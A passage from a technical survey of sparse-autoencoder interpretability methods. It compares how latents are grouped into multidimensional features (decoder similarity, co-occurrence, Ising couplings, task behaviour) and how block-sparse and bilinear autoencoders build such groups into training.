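Engels and colleagues start from their argument that an SAE spreads an irreducible feature over many latents. If many decoder directions share a plane, neighbouring ones must be similar, so clusters of similar directions are a natural place to look. Their procedure is:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, and link the pairs whose cosine reaches a threshold.
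2. Treat each connected set of latents as a cluster.
3. Run the SAE on a large set of activations and, for each cluster *G*, add up only what its latents contribute, $r = \sum_{i \in G} z_i w_i$. Skip tokens on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Reduce these partial reconstructions to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Look for rings and other shapes by eye, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

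They chose the clustering method to suit the size of the SAE. For about 25,000 latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering, which divides a similarity graph into a chosen number of parts, here 1,000. Spectral clustering was difficult to run on the Mistral 7B SAEs, which have 65,536 latents each and therefore 2.1 billion pairs. So they linked each latent only to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected sets as clusters. In layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

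The last step still needs a person. Engels and colleagues looked at roughly 500 clusters by hand for GPT-2 small and 2,000 for Mistral. The ring of weekdays appears in the second and third principal components of its cluster rather than the first two, because the first mostly tracks how strongly the latents fire. To rank clusters automatically, they compute the separability and mixture indices on the planes formed by components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, average each index across the planes, and multiply the separability average by one minus the mixture average. In GPT-2 small, the clusters for weekdays, months and years that they had already found by eye ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the indices differently ranks them 8th, 105th and 12th. The averaging probably makes the ranking worse, because the score for a ring that lies in one plane also includes three planes that don't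 contain it.

The cosine threshold determines which shapes the method can find. Seven evenly spaced directions on a ring, one for each day of the week, have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours. At a threshold of 0.5, each day links to the next, so all seven form one cluster, even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Five evenly spaced directions have a cosine of only 0.31 between neighbours, so the same threshold leaves five isolated latents. Two perpendicular latents that span the plane have a cosine of zero, so no useful threshold would link them. The method therefore works best on SAEs that split a shape into many latents.

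Engels and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well any cluster matched their weekday cluster. The weekday cluster appeared over a range that they consider reasonably stable, between low thresholds that merged all the latents into one cluster and high thresholds that separated them all. Changing the number of nearest neighbours made little difference. But they tested only one known group, and a shape that the SAE tiles more coarsely than the weekdays would need a lower threshold.

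They also argue that the clusters' subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other, because any two directions from different clusters have a cosine below the threshold. This doesn't follow when the directions within a cluster are similar. Take two latents with a cosine of 0.9. A third direction in the same plane, perpendicular to their average, has a cosine of only 0.22 or −0.22 with each. With a threshold of 0.5, it falls outside the cluster, although it lies within the cluster's subspace. So clustering can split a plane between groups, and a cluster that looks complete may be missing part of its feature.

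*Clustering by subspace.* A more direct approach is to look for latents that share a subspace, whether or not they point in similar directions. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The target is a simplex, a shape whose points are mixtures of a few corners, such as a triangle with three corners or a tetrahedron with four. A model that tracked the probabilities of three hidden possibilities could store them as a position in a triangle. The steps are:

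1. Scale all decoder directions to length 1, and choose starting directions that are as spread out as possible, using a matrix factorisation called column-pivoted QR.
2. Run *k*-subspace clustering. This is a version of *k*-means in which each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace instead of a central point, and each direction joins the subspace that fits it best.
3. Do this once with 512 clusters and once with 768, and keep the clusters with an estimated rank of at least 3.
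4. For each remaining cluster, add up its latents' contributions on the tokens where at least one of them fires, as Engels and colleagues do. Fit a small neural network, AANet, that describes each point as a mixture of *K* corners, for every *K* from 2 to 7.
5. Keep the clusters whose reconstruction error stops falling quickly at three or more corners. Two corners would give only a line segment, which a single direction can represent.

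This left 13 clusters of between 4 and 26 latents. Eleven had three corners and two had four. As a control, Levinson divided the latents at random into sets with the same distribution of sizes and applied the same geometric screen. Three random sets passed, with 17, 47 and 51 latents. The clustering therefore found more simplex-like groups than random grouping did, but the control doesn't show that the model uses any of them.

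A fit to a triangle can also come from three latents that each fire near one corner, with no real mixture between the corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact and tests for it by checking whether position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the cluster's best single latent does. Eight of the 13 clusters failed this test on both sets of samples.

Subspace clustering doesn't require a chain of similar directions, so it wouldn't split up a ring tiled by five latents. But it can't detect capture either, because any two directions lie in some plane and any three lie in some three-dimensional space. Two latents that capture a ring therefore look the same as two unrelated latents. Decoder geometry is evidence of a group only when there are more latents than dimensions. The number of clusters also matters because it sets the average cluster size, which is 32 latents with 512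 clusters and about 21 with 768. A group of seven weekday latents would have to share its cluster with other latents unless the clusters varied a lot in size.

*Matching across SAEs.* A group can also come from comparing two SAEs of different widths. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on vectors that each represent the abstract of a scientific paper. To trace feature splitting, they matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller SAE with the most similar decoder direction. Latents with the same match are candidates for the pieces of one split feature. Every latent gets a match, however distant, so a latent for a concept that the smaller SAE doesn't represent would still join some group unless the researcher sets a minimum similarity.

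### Co-occurrence

Decoder directions are fixed once training ends, and they carry no information about when latents fire. Clarke and colleagues group latents by when they fire instead:

1. Run the SAE on about 2 million tokens and record which latents are active on each one. For GPT-2 small, count a latent as active only if its strength exceeds 1.5, which removes weak and noisy activity.
2. For each pair of latents, count the tokens on which both are active.
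3. Convert the count into a Jaccard score, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.
4. Build a graph with the scores as links, and remove weak links. Use a binary search to find the cut-off at which the largest connected cluster has no more than 200 latents.
5. For each remaining cluster, collect texts that activate its latents, and apply principal component analysis to the vectors of latent strengths.

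Suppose one latent fires on 100 tokens and another on 80, with 60 in common. There are 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 tokens on which at least one fires, so the Jaccard score is 60/120 = 0.5. If they fired independently in a sample of 10,000 tokens, they would share fewer than one token on average, and the score would be close to zero.

The Jaccard score stops latents that fire almost everywhere from dominating the graph. If one latent fires on 10,000 tokens and another fires on 100 of them, they share 100 tokens but score only 0.01. The low score is usually desirable, but it also hides real hierarchies, such as a latent for "Monday" that might never fire without a latent for "day of the week". Dividing the shared count by the rarer latent's count would give 1 instead of 0.01 in the numerical example.

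O'Neill and colleagues define a feature family as a frequently active "parent" latent and several rarer "child" latents in the same SAE, where the parent represents a broader concept that the children share. They build families from a graph of co-occurrence scores. In their example from machine-learning papers, an arrow joins two latents when the normalised score exceeds 0.1. Two latents co-occur if they are active for the same abstract, rather than the same token. Latents for two topics that often appear in the same papers would therefore co-occur even if neither topic included the other, so a family may reflect which topics researchers write about together more than how the embedding represents them.

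Clarke and colleagues use one cut-off for the entire graph, so one dense patch can affect every other group. In Gemma-2-2b, many latents fired together on the marker that opens each text, and the binary search had to set a very high cut-off to break up the resulting cluster. Clarke and colleagues solved this by ignoring such special tokens when counting co-occurrences. The GPT-2 small SAEs didn't have the problem because their training had already excluded the opening marker. Any other set of more than 200 tightly linked latents would also raise the cut-off until weaker but genuine groups broke into single latents. The limit of 200 is a practical choice and doesn't correspond to any expected feature size.

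Co-occurrence can also leave out a latent that belongs in the group. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words "two" to "ten", but not "one". To find out why, they trained a linear classifier to detect number words from "one" to "ten", and looked for latents whose decoder directions were similar to the classifier's direction. The latents in the cluster were among the ten most similar. A latent that responds most strongly to "one" was even more similar, but the clustering left it out because it rarely fired on the same tokens as the others. Decoder similarity would have been the better signal for this latent. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the low co-occurrence is related to absorption.

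Shattering is the more serious problem for this method. If Monday and Tuesday each have their own latent, the two latents never fire on the same token, so their Jaccard score is zero, the same as for a Monday latent and a chemical-formula latent that never fire together. The method therefore cannot find a perfectly shattered ring unless another latent, such as one that fires on all weekdays, connects the pieces.

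### Statistical dependence

Two latents that never fire together may still be strongly related, because never firing together is itself a pattern. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model to detect this. The previous section used the signs of its couplings to tell capture, shattering and dilution apart, but the couplings can also identify the groups to begin with:

1. Replace each latent's strength with +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't.
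2. Fit a model in which the logarithm of an on-off pattern's probability equals, up to a constant, one term $h_i s_i$ for every latent plus one term $J_{ij} s_i s_j$ for every pair. Here $s_i$ is the state of latent *i*, $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ is its coupling with latent *j*.
3. Build a graph from the absolute values of the couplings, and use the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected communities in a network, to divide it into groups.
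4. Keep a group only if the first few principal components of its latent strengths account for much more variation than the rest, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every on-off pattern, and even 100 latents have more than 10³⁰ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues instead use pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well each latent's state can be predicted from the states of all the others. They add a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero and choose its strength with a statistical criterion that favours simpler networks.

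For two latents on their own, the coupling has a simple formula. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both fire, $n_{00}$ the number on which neither fires, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers on which only one does. Then

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{n_{11}\, n_{00}}{n_{10}\, n_{01}}$$

In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the pair that fires on 100 and 80 tokens with 60 shared has $n_{11} = 60$, $n_{10} = 40$, $n_{01} = 20$ and $n_{00} = 9{,}880$, so *J* is about 1.65. In another sample of the same size with many dates, a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent might each fire on 1,000 tokens but never together. If they were independent, they would share about 100 tokens. With no shared tokens, the formula gives minus infinity, and the penalty keeps the fitted value finite. Even with one shared token, *J* would be about −1.2. When there is no overlap, the Jaccard score is zero but the coupling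 is strongly negative. Because the Louvain step uses absolute values, it can still put the two latents in the same group.

This depends on having enough data. In 2 million tokens of ordinary text, two independent latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens would share about half a token on average. Seeing no overlap is then consistent with chance, and a sensible penalty will set the coupling to zero. Many latents in a wide SAE are rare, and couplings between rare latents are hard to estimate from general text. Conditioning on the other latents may help. If some of them mark contexts in which a weekday is likely, a lack of overlap between two weekday latents in those contexts is more surprising.

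The Ising model's other advantage over simple counts is that it conditions on the remaining latents. Suppose one latent fires on every token in sports articles, and within those articles a latent for team names and a latent for scores each fire on 20% of tokens, independently of each other. Neither fires elsewhere. They fire together on 4% of the sports tokens, and at least one fires on 36%, so their Jaccard score is 0.11. If sports articles make up 1% of the text, the two fire together 100 times as often as chance predicts. But within sports articles, knowing whether one fires doesn't help predict whether the other does. The Ising model can therefore fit the data with zero coupling between them, and it couples each of them to the sports latent instead.

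The table compares these signals for several pairs of latents, using the evenly spaced ring of weekdays and assuming each day is equally common.

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Jaccard score | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular latents that capture a ring, both active at every point | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| Monday and Tuesday latents, each active only on its own day | 0.62 | 0 | Negative |
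| Monday and Thursday latents, each active only on its own day | −0.90 | 0 | Negative |
| A latent for all weekdays and one for Monday | Varies | 0.14 | Positive |
| Two unrelated latents | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Only the coupling separates all the related pairs from the unrelated one, at least when there is enough data.

A coupling of zero is equivalent to independence, given all the other latents, only if every on-off pattern has some chance of occurring. SAEs don't meet this condition exactly. A TopK SAE rules out every pattern that doesn't have exactly *k* active latents, and perfectly shattered latents rule out every pattern in which two of them are on. The fitted couplings can still be useful as measures of association, but they don't show exactly which latents are independent. The model also has one coupling for every pair of latents, or about 537 million for the 32,768-latent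 SAE that Bhalla and colleagues applied it to.

That SAE was a BatchTopK model trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The method recovered three shapes they had already found with labelled data and one that was new to them. They nevertheless describe grouping after training as a workaround. They argue that capture and shattering produce clear communities in the graph but dilution doesn't, which is why they need the extra check on principal components. They also found that trained SAEs mostly dilute shapes, so the method is weakest on the most common arrangement.

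### Task behaviour

These methods all describe the code on general text. Another approach groups latents by how they behave on a chosen task. On a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", a latent for capitalised words and a latent for Monday might both fire on the same token, but only the Monday latent would matter for the answer.

One method groups latents by attribution score, which estimates how much a latent contributes to a particular output. Two latents belong together if their scores correlate across prompts. According to Clarke and colleagues, Parsons and colleagues (2024) defined co-occurrence this way and asked whether steering on the resulting pairs had a different effect from steering on random pairs. This method should exclude latents that are active but irrelevant to the output. It could also group latents that never fire on the same token, if they contribute to the same answers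 from different positions in the prompt.

Deng and colleagues apply a stricter rule to activations and build a network that runs across layers. They link latents whose activations have a correlation above 0.9, leaving out latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens. This density limit removes latents that are active on most inputs and would otherwise connect unrelated parts of the network. High correlations are easy to reach on a short prompt, though, because two latents that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of 1 whatever they represent. The threshold is therefore less selective when the prompts are less varied. A group that spans several layers may also be one concept that the model carries forward. Such a group is useful for intervening on the concept, but it isn't by itself evidence that the concept needs several dimensions in any one layer.

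Engels and colleagues considered defining features by their effect on a task, before choosing the statistical definition that they use. Let *P* be a projection onto a subspace, *M* the rest of the model, and *h* a function that reads off the answer. The subspace is a representation space for a set of prompts if, for any two prompts with activations *x* and *x′*,

$$h\big(M((I-P)\,x + P\,x')\big) = h\big(M(x')\big)$$

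A subspace meets this condition if moving only its part of the activation from one prompt to another always moves the answer too. The whole activation space meets it trivially, so we look for the smallest subspace that does. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the task needs a multidimensional representation. On the weekday ring, a line through Monday would fail because Tuesday and Sunday project to the same point on it.

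This is the closest of all these criteria to what the model computes, and it could in principle confirm a group that another method had proposed. But it requires a specific set of prompts with known answers. Engels and colleagues rejected it as their main definition because they wanted to search for features without knowing in advance what to look for. Grouping by behaviour on a task has the same drawback. Latents that form a tight group on calendar arithmetic may be largely unrelated in a news article, and a feature that the task doesn't use won't appear at all.

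### Comparing the signals

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the same latents. They started with three shapes in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels they knew: colours, days of the week and temperature. For each shape, they chose the three latents that labelled data identified as most important, and scored all pairs of the nine latents with each measure:

- the cosine between decoder directions;
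- the conditional probability that one latent fires given that the other does;
- the Pearson correlation between activation strengths;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often chance predicts;
- the Ising coupling.

A good measure gives high scores to latents from the same shape and low scores to latents from different shapes, so the table of scores shows three clear blocks. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the cleanest blocks, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to recover them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that membership in a shape depends on which latents fire together, not on their decoder directions.

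There is little evidence for this. Nine latents make 36 pairs, of which only 9 are within a shape, and the judgement is based on how the blocks look. The test also starts with latents already selected using labelled data. In a real search, a measure would have to pick out the same latents from tens of thousands of others, many of which may be related to more than one shape.

The choice of latents may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. To measure how many latents a shape needs, Bhalla and colleagues select latents greedily. They take the decoder direction that explains the most variation, remove what it explains, and repeat. This favours directions that differ from those already chosen. If they picked the three latents for each shape in the same way, the selection itself would tend to make decoder cosine low within a shape.

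Conditional co-activation did well, which suggests that the test included little shattering. Latents that never fire together have a conditional probability of zero, the same as unrelated latents, so the measure could produce clear blocks only if the selected latents overlapped. The comparison therefore supports using co-activation for overlapping latents, but it doesn't test groups whose latents never fire together, where the Ising model should have its largest advantage. When latents overlap, counting how often one fires given the other takes much less computation than fitting hundreds of millions of couplings.

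Decoder cosine failed in Bhalla and colleagues' test, but Engels and colleagues used it to find weekday rings in two models. Their SAEs seem to have tiled the ring finely enough to form a chain of similar directions, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' test used only three latents per shape, which leaves much larger gaps. So decoder cosine is probably unreliable when only a few latents from a shape are available. Engels and colleagues suggest combining the signals, for example by linking two latents by the larger of their cosine and Jaccard score. This would catch both finely tiled shapes and captured ones, but it would miss a coarsely shattered ring, whose latents have dissimilar directions and no overlap.

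How a group's points are plotted also affects whether a shape is visible. For the days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared the original activations with three views based on the top three latents: the activations projected onto the span of the latents' decoder directions, the partial reconstruction from those latents, and the raw latent strengths. The projection recovered the continuous shape most faithfully. Clarke and colleagues plot latent strengths, and Engels and colleagues plot partial reconstructions, so both may miss structure that a projection would reveal. But the projection includes everything the model stores in that subspace, even what the latents fail to encode. A clean ring in the projection is therefore evidence that the latents point into the right subspace, but a clean ring in the partial reconstruction is better evidence that the latents themselves encode it.

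## SAEs trained with groups built in

Every method for finding groups after training depends on what the SAE learned, so these methods have little structure to detect when a ring is diluted. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods should treat geometric objects, and not only directions, as the basic units of interpretation. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 come close to this by training a block of coordinates as one unit.

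### How SASA works

Dalili and Mahdavi designed the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) in response to their results on splitting. It divides its code into *K* blocks of *r* coordinates. Each block *k* has an encoder matrix $E_k$ with *r* rows and a decoder matrix $D_k$ with *r* columns. Given an activation *h*, SASA

1. computes the coordinates of every block, $p_k = E_k h$;
2. keeps the *s* blocks with the greatest length $\|p_k\|_2$ and sets the others to zero;
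3. adds up the contributions $D_k p_k$ of the blocks it kept.

A block's coordinates don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative. Two coordinates are therefore enough for a block to represent every point on a ring centred on the origin, while a ReLU SAE needs three latents to do this.

Suppose activations have four entries, and a SASA has two blocks of two coordinates but can activate only one block per token. Block A reads and writes the first two entries, which hold the weekday ring of radius 5. Block B reads and writes the other two. For a Tuesday token with *h* = (3.12, 3.91, 1, −2), block A's coordinates are (3.12, 3.91), with length 5.00, and block B's are (1, −2), with length 2.24. SASA keeps block A, the longer one, and returns (3.12, 3.91, 0, 0), so the squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. If both blocks could be active, the reconstruction would be exact.

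All seven weekdays have length 5 in block A, so the selection doesn't depend on the day. A rule that kept the two largest single coordinates would keep both of block A's coordinates on Tuesday, but on Monday, at (5, 0), it would keep one from each block.

SASA's training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i-\hat{h}_i\|_2^2+\lambda_{dim}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|D_kE_k\|_*$$

The matrix $W_k = D_kE_k$ maps an activation directly to block *k*'s contribution. Its nuclear norm, $\|W_k\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the block transmits its input along each of a set of perpendicular axes. In the example, each block has two singular values of 1, so the penalty is 4λ. The nuclear norm equals the minimum of half the sum of squared entries in $D_k$ and $E_k$ over all pairs of matrices whose product is $W_k$, so penalizing it acts much like ordinary weight decay.

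The penalty lets a block use fewer dimensions than it has. For a block on its own, let $c_j$ be the average squared activation along axis *j*, counting tokens where the block is off as zero. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a best singular value of $1 - \lambda/(2c_j)$, or zero if that is negative. If the weekday ring is present on every token, each axis of its plane has $c_j = 12.5$, so with λ = 1 the best singular value is 0.96. An axis that carries only noise, with $c_j = 0.3$, gets zero. A block of six coordinates would then use two axes for the ring and drop the other four.

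This rule penalises rare features more. If the ring were present on only 2% of tokens, $c_j$ would be 0.25, and the block would drop the ring as well. A penalty small enough to preserve rare features may therefore be too small to remove unneeded axes from blocks that hold common features.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on artificial activations with known features, using blocks ten coordinates wide. The penalty lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for blocks matched to eight-dimensional features. These changes are in the intended direction, but the blocks for one-dimensional features still used about three more dimensions than they needed.

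### The recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in an idealised case, SASA's loss is lowest when a feature is kept in one block. They assume a single feature of dimension $d_f \ge 2$ whose activations are spread evenly over the full sphere of radius *t* in its subspace. They also assume that blocks have at least $d_f$ coordinates, that one block is active per input, and that $0 < \lambda_{dim} < t^2/d_f$. Then at every global minimum of the expected loss, the same block is active on almost every input, and the column space of its matrix $W_k$ is exactly the feature's subspace. Under an L1 penalty, by contrast, adding redundant directions to a basis lowers the loss.

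A block covering only part of the sphere still needs all $d_f$ axes, so splitting the sphere among blocks increases the penalty. On the ring of radius 5 with λ = 1, a single block reaches a loss of 1.96. If one block instead handles the points closer to the horizontal axis and another handles those closer to the vertical axis, each half of the ring still varies in both directions. The penalty then applies to four axes instead of two, and the lowest possible loss is 3.73.

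The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not find. When two blocks split the ring, the best encoder for each block gives it the greater length on exactly its own half, so the selection rule would preserve the split.

The restriction to one active block also matters. If two blocks can be active, one can hold the horizontal axis and the other the vertical axis, with both active on every input. The loss is again 1.96, because the reconstruction and the penalised axes are the same. Then only competition from other features for the active slots favours a single block. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found that trained blocks split features in this way, although its models had no nuclear-norm penalty.

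Real activations contain many features, so SASA also has to select the right blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi cite an older result for a known dictionary with perpendicular directions inside each block. An iterative search finds the correct *s* blocks in noiseless data if

$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. With ten active blocks, μ must be below 0.053. In a GPT-2 SASA with ten active blocks, the median pair among the 500 most active blocks had a largest cosine of 0.131. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still work well, but this guarantee doesn't apply. SASA also selects blocks with a single pass through its encoder instead of a search, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave the analysis of that step to future work.

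### The GPT-2 model and a fair comparison

The main GPT-2 SASA has 4,096 blocks of width 6, with 20 active on each token, for a total of 24,576 decoder columns and 120 active coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small from 300 million tokens of web text. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that have 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120.

Matching the number of units instead would be misleading. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 20 active would have a sixth as many decoder directions as SASA and would describe each token with 20 numbers instead of 120, so any advantage for SASA could come from its size alone.

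Even when the SAE and SASA have the same number of columns and active coordinates, the SAE is more flexible because it can activate any 120 of its latents, while SASA has to activate whole blocks. Specifying which 120 of 24,576 latents are active takes about 1,089 bits, while specifying which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active takes only about 179. We would therefore expect the SAE to reconstruct activations somewhat better at this size and sparsity, and it does.

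Fel and colleagues address this by comparing total description length, the sum of the bits needed to encode the active units, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the shortest came from blocks of two to four coordinates.

The GPT-2 comparison isn't perfectly matched, because SASA was trained with a learning-rate warm-up and normalised inputs, and the other SAEs were trained with neither. Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison with a published SAE for Mistral 7B is matched much less closely. The published SAE has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285, while SASA has 32,768 columns and 80 active coordinates.

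### Other block-sparse designs

Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers. Like Dalili and Mahdavi, they treat an activation as a noisy sum of a few concepts, each in its own subspace. If a concept is either absent or equally likely to be anywhere in a ball within its subspace, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a fixed cost for each active block. The cost doesn't depend on the block's coordinates. They build three versions:

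- The Vanilla version has separate encoder and decoder matrices and keeps the *k* blocks of greatest length. It is essentially SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty.
- The Grassmannian version uses perpendicular unit directions within each block, and its encoder is the transposed decoder times one learned scale. A block's strength is therefore proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace.
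- The Group Lasso version shortens every block by a threshold and removes those that reach zero. With a threshold of 1, a block at (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), so its length falls from 5 to 4.

The Group Lasso penalty is the sum of the L2 norms of the blocks' activations. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't depend on how the axes are oriented within a block, which removes the incentive to add a diagonal latent.

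*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* changes the selection rule to make two blocks less likely to share a feature. Its Tournament Top-K goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already accepted. If the overlap between two blocks later passes a higher threshold, the one that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. The contests begin only after about 16 passes through the data, because many pairs overlap early in training and later come to represent different features.

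Fel and colleagues also examine two designs with different assumptions. SMixAE keeps a ReLU inside its multidimensional units, so each unit covers only a cone, and a two-coordinate unit can't represent a ring centred on the origin. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace. This suits separate regions, but if a token encodes both a weekday and a city name, its activation is a sum of points from two subspaces, and a weighted average of points from those subspaces can't fully reproduce it.

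### Bilinear autoencoders

Bilinear autoencoders, which *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applied to the search for manifolds, make each latent a quadratic function of the activation instead of adding coordinates to it. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, define the strength of latent *i* as

$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x$$

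where $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix. The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^{\top}$, which contains the product of every pair of entries in *x*. For a 768-dimensional activation, this matrix has 589,824 entries, so training computes the error without ever writing it out.

Dooms and colleagues compare three assumptions about shape. An atomic latent squares the projection onto one direction, so it measures how far the activation extends along a line, regardless of sign. A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few such squares. A quadratic latent can use any symmetric matrix that the model's size allows. On the weekday ring, the composite latent $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals 25 for every day, so one latent detects the entire ring. Its value doesn't identify the day, but its matrix specifies the plane to project the activations onto. If the plus were a minus, the latent would increase with the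 size of the projection onto one direction and decrease with the size of the other.

Reconstructing $xx^{\top}$ also discards the sign of the whole activation, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same matrix. This suits a concept that the model stores along a line in both directions, but it makes opposite points on a ring indistinguishable without the original activations.

Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. Quadratic latents reconstructed best and atomic latents worst in every layer tested. That is weak evidence for multidimensional features, since each looser version includes the stricter ones as special cases and should reconstruct at least as well. The fitted matrices are more informative. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the variance of most composite latents, though some needed more. In one latent, uses of the word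 "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the space they spanned together agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. The second figure is for the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show that any particular group of dimensions is stable. They leave causal tests of the latents to future work.

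### Supervised blocks

Labels can determine which concept each block holds. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) start with a list of concepts, such as hair colours and poses, and give each one ten coordinates. A concept's coordinates are zero when it is absent from an input, and take the same learned values in every input where it is present. The researchers train the decoder and these values together, without an encoder, to reconstruct about 1,500 prompt embeddings from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

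Because a concept's ten values never change, it always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, so it can express less than an ordinary latent, whose strength varies. The design therefore assumes that each concept is a fixed point, and it would need seven concepts to represent a ring of weekdays. El Harzli and colleagues also describe a version with an encoder, whose coordinates could vary between inputs. They tested the fixed version by swapping brown hair for blond in combinations absent from the training data. The hair changed in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, although other parts of the image sometimes changed too.

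*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* keeps the Vanilla block design and uses labelled objects in images to guide training. Each labelled category starts with a block aligned to the directions in which its image patches are strongest. Two extra losses then train selected blocks to reconstruct the difference between object and background, and to respond where the object is. The labels aren't needed after training.

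A block's starting directions seem to matter. AI reviewers judged whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning, without being told which method produced the block. They found a shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for GGF, and in 67.9% for a block model with the same object losses but without GGF's starting directions and adaptive loss weights. The comparison doesn't include single latents, so it supports guiding blocks but doesn't show that blocks are better than single latents. GGF also compares two related designs, SLiCS and Concept-SAE. SLiCS learns a set of directions with non-negative strengths for each concept, and Concept-SAE combines units trained to detect and locate named concepts with unlabelled ones.

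### The costs of building groups in

Most of these designs fix the block size in advance, but no one size suits every feature. Fel and colleagues gave blocks up to 16 coordinates on DINOv3, and the mean stable rank was about 3. Some features need more dimensions than that. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, they found a block that represents the orientation of curves. Although orientation is a single angle, 89% of the block's variance lies in three planes. As the curve makes a full turn, the activations go around one plane once, another twice and the third three times. A block with three coordinates couldn't hold all six dimensions.

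*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tried mixing block sizes on artificial data but failed to make it work. With 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, the larger blocks were selected too often because their lengths tend to be greater. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favoured one-dimensional blocks instead, and two other selection methods also failed. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training didn't reach it. Once a block had learned a feature, moving that feature to another block would have raised the loss for a long stretch of training.

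Blocks that are too large can also collect unrelated features. The same study found up to three one-dimensional features in one block. Two unrelated features that often occur together take up two active slots in separate blocks but only one in a shared block. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty doesn't counteract this advantage, because two perpendicular axes contribute the same amount whether they belong to one block or two. Applying the separability and mixture indices to a block's coordinates would be a reasonable way to check whether those coordinates belong together.

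The axes within a block are also arbitrary. If we rotate block A's axes by 45 degrees, Tuesday's coordinates change from (3.12, 3.91) to (4.97, 0.56), while its length and reconstruction stay the same. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to a block's contributions to find how its concept varies. This orders the axes by variance, which needn't match any meaningful quantity. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates within it, and that they often rely on manual inspection.

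Finally, researchers have to train a new model, even for a layer that already has a published SAE with labelled latents. Most of the computation goes into running the language model to collect activations. For Mistral 7B, collecting activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's training computation on the same tokens. The main Mistral SASA used 500 million tokens. Grouping the latents of an existing SAE also requires activations, but far fewer of them. Clarke and colleagues used about 2 million tokens.

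## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows exactly which features a language model has, so when an SAE learns seven weekday latents, researchers can't check whether these are seven features or seven pieces of one. With synthetic data they can, because they choose the features themselves. They give each feature a subspace, add a few features together to make each artificial activation, and train an SAE on the results. They can then check each latent or group against the known features, and change one condition at a time, such as a feature's dimension or the number of active latents.

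### Composed features and absorbed parents

The early toy models, from 2024, contained only one-dimensional features, but they show how an SAE can still produce something that looks like a group.

In one experiment, four independent features lay in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 and present on 20% of inputs. An SAE with an L1 penalty and eight latents should have learned the four features and left four latents unused. Instead, it left two unused, used one to duplicate an existing latent, and pointed the other halfway between two of the features. This composed latent fired in place of the two features' own latents whenever both were present. Separate latents represent the pair with strengths that add up to 2, while the composed latent needs only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore falls by almost 30% on the 4% of inputs that contain both features. The diagonal latent in a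 plane lowers the loss in the same way, but this plane contains two unrelated concepts.

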